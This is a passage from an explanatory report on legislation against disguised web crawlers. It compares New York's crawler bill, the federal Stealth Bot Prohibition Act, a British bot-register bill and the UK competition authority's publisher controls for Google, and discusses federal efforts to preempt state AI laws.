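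New York is already defending another disclosure requirement in court. A 2025 state law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A trade association challenged it as unconstitutional, and in June the case was before the federal appeals court that covers New York, according to Clark Hill. A ruling against the state would give Hochul a reason to seek changes to the crawler bill's purpose disclosure. But the court may never rule, because lawmakers also passed a bill in 2026 that would replace the pricing disclosure with a ban on setting prices this way.

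## The federal and British bills on hidden bots

Seven weeks after New York's bill passed, three members of Congress introduced a federal bill that would protect all websites, not only news sites. In Britain, a member of Parliament has proposed a register of bot operators, and the competition authority has ordered Google to give publishers more control over how it uses their pages.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

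Florida Republicans Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis and North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) on 23 July 2026. Martinez and colleagues describe it as broader than New York's bill in both scope and prohibitions. U.S. Congress' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) covers any "website, digital platform, or online service". Most of the backers listed in the Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) are news and magazine publishers, but the list also includes Reddit, which has sued several companies over scraping.

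The bill's definition of a bot uses almost the same words as the New York bill's definition of a crawler. It defines a stealth bot as one that accesses a site "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". It contains two bans, and only the first is close to New York's.

The first ban would apply to anyone who deploys a stealth bot in a way "reasonably likely" to harm or burden a website or other internet service, technically or commercially. The text doesn't require the harm to fall on the site the bot visits. That could help Reddit, which accused SerpApi of collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results.

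The second ban would forbid anyone to intentionally disguise a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service". It has no harm test, so a chatbot company could break it by sending a single request under Chrome's name to get around a newspaper's block, even if the newspaper lost nothing. New York's attorney general, by contrast, would have to show that the crawling was harmful. The second ban wouldn't apply to a scraper that posed as Googlebot, because Googlebot isn't human, but that scraper would still be a stealth bot under the first ban.

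AI agents that work inside a user's browser, such as Claude for Chrome, are harder to judge. Anthropic could argue that it never tried to make the agent look human and that the agent simply uses the browser it runs in. A website could reply that Anthropic knows the agent will look human to the site. Under New York's bill, this dispute would matter only if the agent did harm, but under the second federal ban, it could decide the case.

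The bill has no exemptions for research, journalism, archiving or security testing, so it would apply to investigations like The Markup's, in which crawlers posed as Firefox to study Amazon's search results. The first ban probably wouldn't stop such a project, since a modest number of requests would hardly burden Amazon. That ban concerns how someone deploys a bot, not what a reporter writes afterwards, so it wouldn't cover harm to Amazon's business from an unflattering story. The second ban is a bigger threat because a reporter might use a language model to sort thousands of collected pages, and "in connection with" is loose enough to cover that.

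### Who would enforce the federal bill

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could ask a court to stop violations and impose a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, not per day, adjusted for inflation. If a disguised crawler harmed ten sites for 30 days and each site counted as one violation, the maximum would be $530,000, compared with $4.5 million under New York's bill.

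The FTC might be able to collect more, because the bill gives it the same powers it has under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which counts each day of some continuing violations separately. Counted by day, the same crawling could lead to $15.9 million in penalties. The Act also requires judges to consider a company's culpability and ability to pay, so in setting penalties they might have guidance that New York's bill doesn't provide.

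States could also sue under the federal bill and recover damages for their residents. If a disguised crawler cost an Albany newspaper $800 in extra hosting, New York's attorney general could try to recover the $800 for the newspaper. Under New York's own bill, the state would keep any penalty. A state would have to notify the FTC, and it couldn't sue under the federal bill if the FTC or the Justice Department was already suing the same company over the same violation.

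The federal bill gives the FTC only its ordinary jurisdiction, which generally doesn't cover genuine charities, so the agency might be unable to sue the Internet Archive or Common Crawl. A state attorney general still could, because the bans apply to any "person" and the states' power to sue has no such limit.

Website owners couldn't sue under the bill or use it to get a subpoena. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* says the bill would give publishers "the tools to block bad bots", but those tools would consist of the bots' own disclosures. A publisher with only an IP address would have to persuade an agency to investigate. Bilirakis also oversold the bill when he complained of bots that take content "without permission or compensation", since the bill, like New York's, requires neither.

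The federal bill wouldn't override New York's. It preserves "any right, limitation, or remedy" under other federal or state laws, so an operator could face penalties under both bills for the same crawling.

According to congressional records, the House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, on which Lee and Bilirakis both sit. The Alliance's campaign page lists only the original three sponsors. Unless the bill passes both houses before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

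### The British register of bots

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP and former minister, introduced the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill on 17 June 2026. It would provide for the registration of operators of "specified automated online software" and set duties for them, including duties about accessing other people's online material (UK Parliament, 2026). Neither American bill includes a register.

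Parliament hadn't yet published the bill's full text when *Automated Bots*, by the law firm Wiggin, described the proposal, so the details come from its supporters. InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* quotes the News Media Association, a British publishers' group that backs the bill, as saying it would apply to bots that "systematically access and copy content from UK websites". Operators would have to declare who they are and why they want the content. Wiggin says the bill wouldn't regulate AI models, determine how software may use data or change copyright law.

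In The House's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), Hinds compared the bots to unmarked vans whose drivers empty a warehouse every day. He mentioned shops whose sites crash because bots keep collecting prices, and airlines whose customers can't book because bots put flights in a cart and never pay. The airline example doesn't match the bill well, because a bot that holds seats does harm by blocking bookings and may not copy any content.

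Hinds also wrote that website owners can't identify or verify 99% of bots. That seems to be a misreading of Fastly's figure, which covers bots that are unwanted *or* unverifiable.

Hinds's bill is a private member's bill, one proposed by an MP who is not a minister. He won a place in the ballot, a draw that gives a few MPs priority for the limited debating time on certain Fridays. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first debate, for 16 October 2026.

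Most such bills fail at this stage because they run out of time, as Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* explains. By contrast, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading. If MPs don't reach a private member's bill before the day's debates end, it can go forward only if nobody objects. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records that a clerk read out a bill on ticket sales, someone called "Object", and the House put the bill off to another Friday. Objections then delayed bills on peat, women's pensions and tool theft in the same way.

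Opponents can also keep talking until time runs out. To stop them, a bill's supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote to end the debate, on a day when many are away in their constituencies. The register is another obstacle because it would probably cost public money, and only a minister can ask the House of Commons to approve spending under a bill.

The British government has shown little interest in a bill like this. In 2025 it resisted attempts in the House of Lords to make AI developers disclose more about the copyrighted works they use, according to Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*. In March 2026 it decided against immediate changes to copyright law on AI training and said it would support industry-led technical standards. Ministers could back a crawler register without reversing that decision, because the register isn't a copyright law. Tobitt thought the bill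 was unlikely to pass without their support, though it might influence other legislation.

Even with government support, the bill would be hard to enforce against foreign operators. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that finding the real operator of a bot and pursuing it across borders would remain "complex and resource-intensive". A register would list the companies willing to sign up, and someone running a hidden scraper from another country has little reason to do so.

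### Britain's rules for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is instead regulating one company. It designated Google as having strategic market status in search, a legal label for a firm with lasting power over an important digital market. This lets the CMA set rules for Google, called conduct requirements, without having to define a crawler or work out who operates it.

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers control how it uses their search content in generative AI, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The order covers AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) and AI services outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a shop or a one-person newsletter gets the same controls as a newspaper.

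New York's bill would make Google disclose that its crawler collects pages for both search and AI, but a newspaper would still have to accept both uses or refuse both. The CMA's order lets a newspaper refuse the AI use and stay in search, and it bars Google from lowering the newspaper's ranking for refusing.

The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to offer a control for individual pages. With that control, a newspaper could keep one investigation out of AI summaries while allowing its weather reports. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). Newspapers in Albany may therefore get more control over Google from a British regulator than from the New York legislature.

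The CMA's method works because Google is easy to find, has a large business in Britain, and risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't comply. The method doesn't work against a small scraper that nobody can identify. The CMA can designate only very large companies, and it has to investigate each one first.

### How the three bills compare

The table's British column is based on Parliament's summary and the supporters' statements.

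| | New York (S9934A) | Federal (H.R. 9915) | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected sites | news outlets with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | all websites and online services | UK websites |
| Disclosure | crawler's name, version and company, and every possible use | identity and any proposed use | identity and purpose, plus a register |
| Harm test | damage or burden to the site, or other economic harm | likely harm to technical or commercial operation; none for AI bots posing as people | none announced |
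| Enforcement | state attorney general | FTC and the states | not announced |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 per day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation | not announced |
| Exemptions | none for research, journalism or archiving | none | not announced |
| Status | passed both houses; no signature reported | in a House committee | second reading set for 16 October 2026 |

The federal bill settles several questions that New York's leaves open. An operator wouldn't have to guess whether a small site is a covered news source, because every site is covered. It would have to disclose "any proposed use" of a page, whereas New York's bill covers everything the page "could be used for". So HudsonBot's operator, Hudson Search, could leave out a sale in 2028 that nobody had yet proposed. The federal wording would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

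The federal bill also goes further in covering companies that hire others to scrape. It applies to anyone who would "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot. An AI company that ordered a scraper to collect a newspaper's archive would probably be liable. Under New York's bill, it might avoid liability because it didn't deploy the crawler itself. A company that bought a ready-made collection might avoid liability under both bills.

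The "reasonably likely" standard is clearer about proof of injury than New York's act, which combines a harm test with a clause that no injury need be proved. The FTC would have to show a likely effect but not an actual loss. A federal law would also avoid the Commerce Clause objection that New York is regulating conduct outside its borders, because Congress has the power to regulate business between states.

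The federal bill also defines a bot to include any "client" or "user agent", which, read literally, covers a reader's browser. It doesn't specify how large a burden has to be or what counts as one violation. It sets no format for the purpose disclosure and doesn't authorize the FTC to issue regulations that could set one.

The federal text is worse in two respects. It requires "prior disclosure", a drafting mistake that New York's lawmakers fixed in May, although another clause refers to disclosure "at the time access is requested". It also requires a "valid and accurate" user-agent string without requiring it to name a company, whereas New York's rule can at least be read to require the operator's name.

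The British bill could avoid some of these problems. If it covers only software that copies content "systematically", it will leave out browsers and most link previews. A register could let publishers look up each operator's name and purpose in a standard form. But the final text might not use the supporters' wording, and the register would still depend on operators telling the truth.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

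President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI differently from one another. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would need a legal argument against New York's bill. The two obvious ones rest on the Commerce Clause and the First Amendment. A private company could also use them, so the order would mainly add a well-funded plaintiff. The bill might attract the task force's attention because the order singles out laws that unconstitutionally force AI developers or deployers to disclose information. The Commerce Department's list was due in March 2026, a month before Senator Gianaris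 introduced the bill, so a list published on time couldn't have included it.

The loss of broadband money could make Governor Hochul hesitate. But she signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, little more than a week after Trump's order, and a crawler law challenges his policy much less.

Congress could override New York's bill. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, especially on how companies develop it. The framework would let states keep general laws, such as those against fraud. Its effect on the crawler bill would depend on whether a rule for all crawlers counts as an AI law.

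The New York bill's text suggests that it covers crawlers whether or not they use AI. A short script that downloads a list of pages is a crawler under the bill, but it isn't AI under the usual federal definition, which H.R. 9915 also uses. That definition covers systems that use a model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The New York bill would put the same duties on the script, a traditional search crawler and an AI agent.

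The bill's history supports the opposite view. Its stated aim, as quoted by Tobitt, is to "prevent AI companies from deploying stealth crawlers" that damage news sites. The bill names AI agents among its examples, and AI training is the use that publishers most want operators to disclose. A company challenging the law would cite all of this.

An earlier proposal suggests which state AI laws Congress might leave in force. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The ban exempted general laws that treat AI systems the same as other systems with similar functions. New York's bill would probably have qualified, because it gives an AI agent the same duties as an ordinary crawler that fetches the same article. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

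A new federal law with a narrower exception could block part of the New York bill and leave the rest. If Congress barred states from setting any rules for AI systems, New York might lose its power over AI agents but keep it over simple scrapers, including those that collect training data for AI companies. A ban on state rules for AI *development* could have nearly the opposite effect. OpenAI could argue that collecting training data is part of developing a model. Fetching an article for a user is not, so New York might keep its power over agents that do this.
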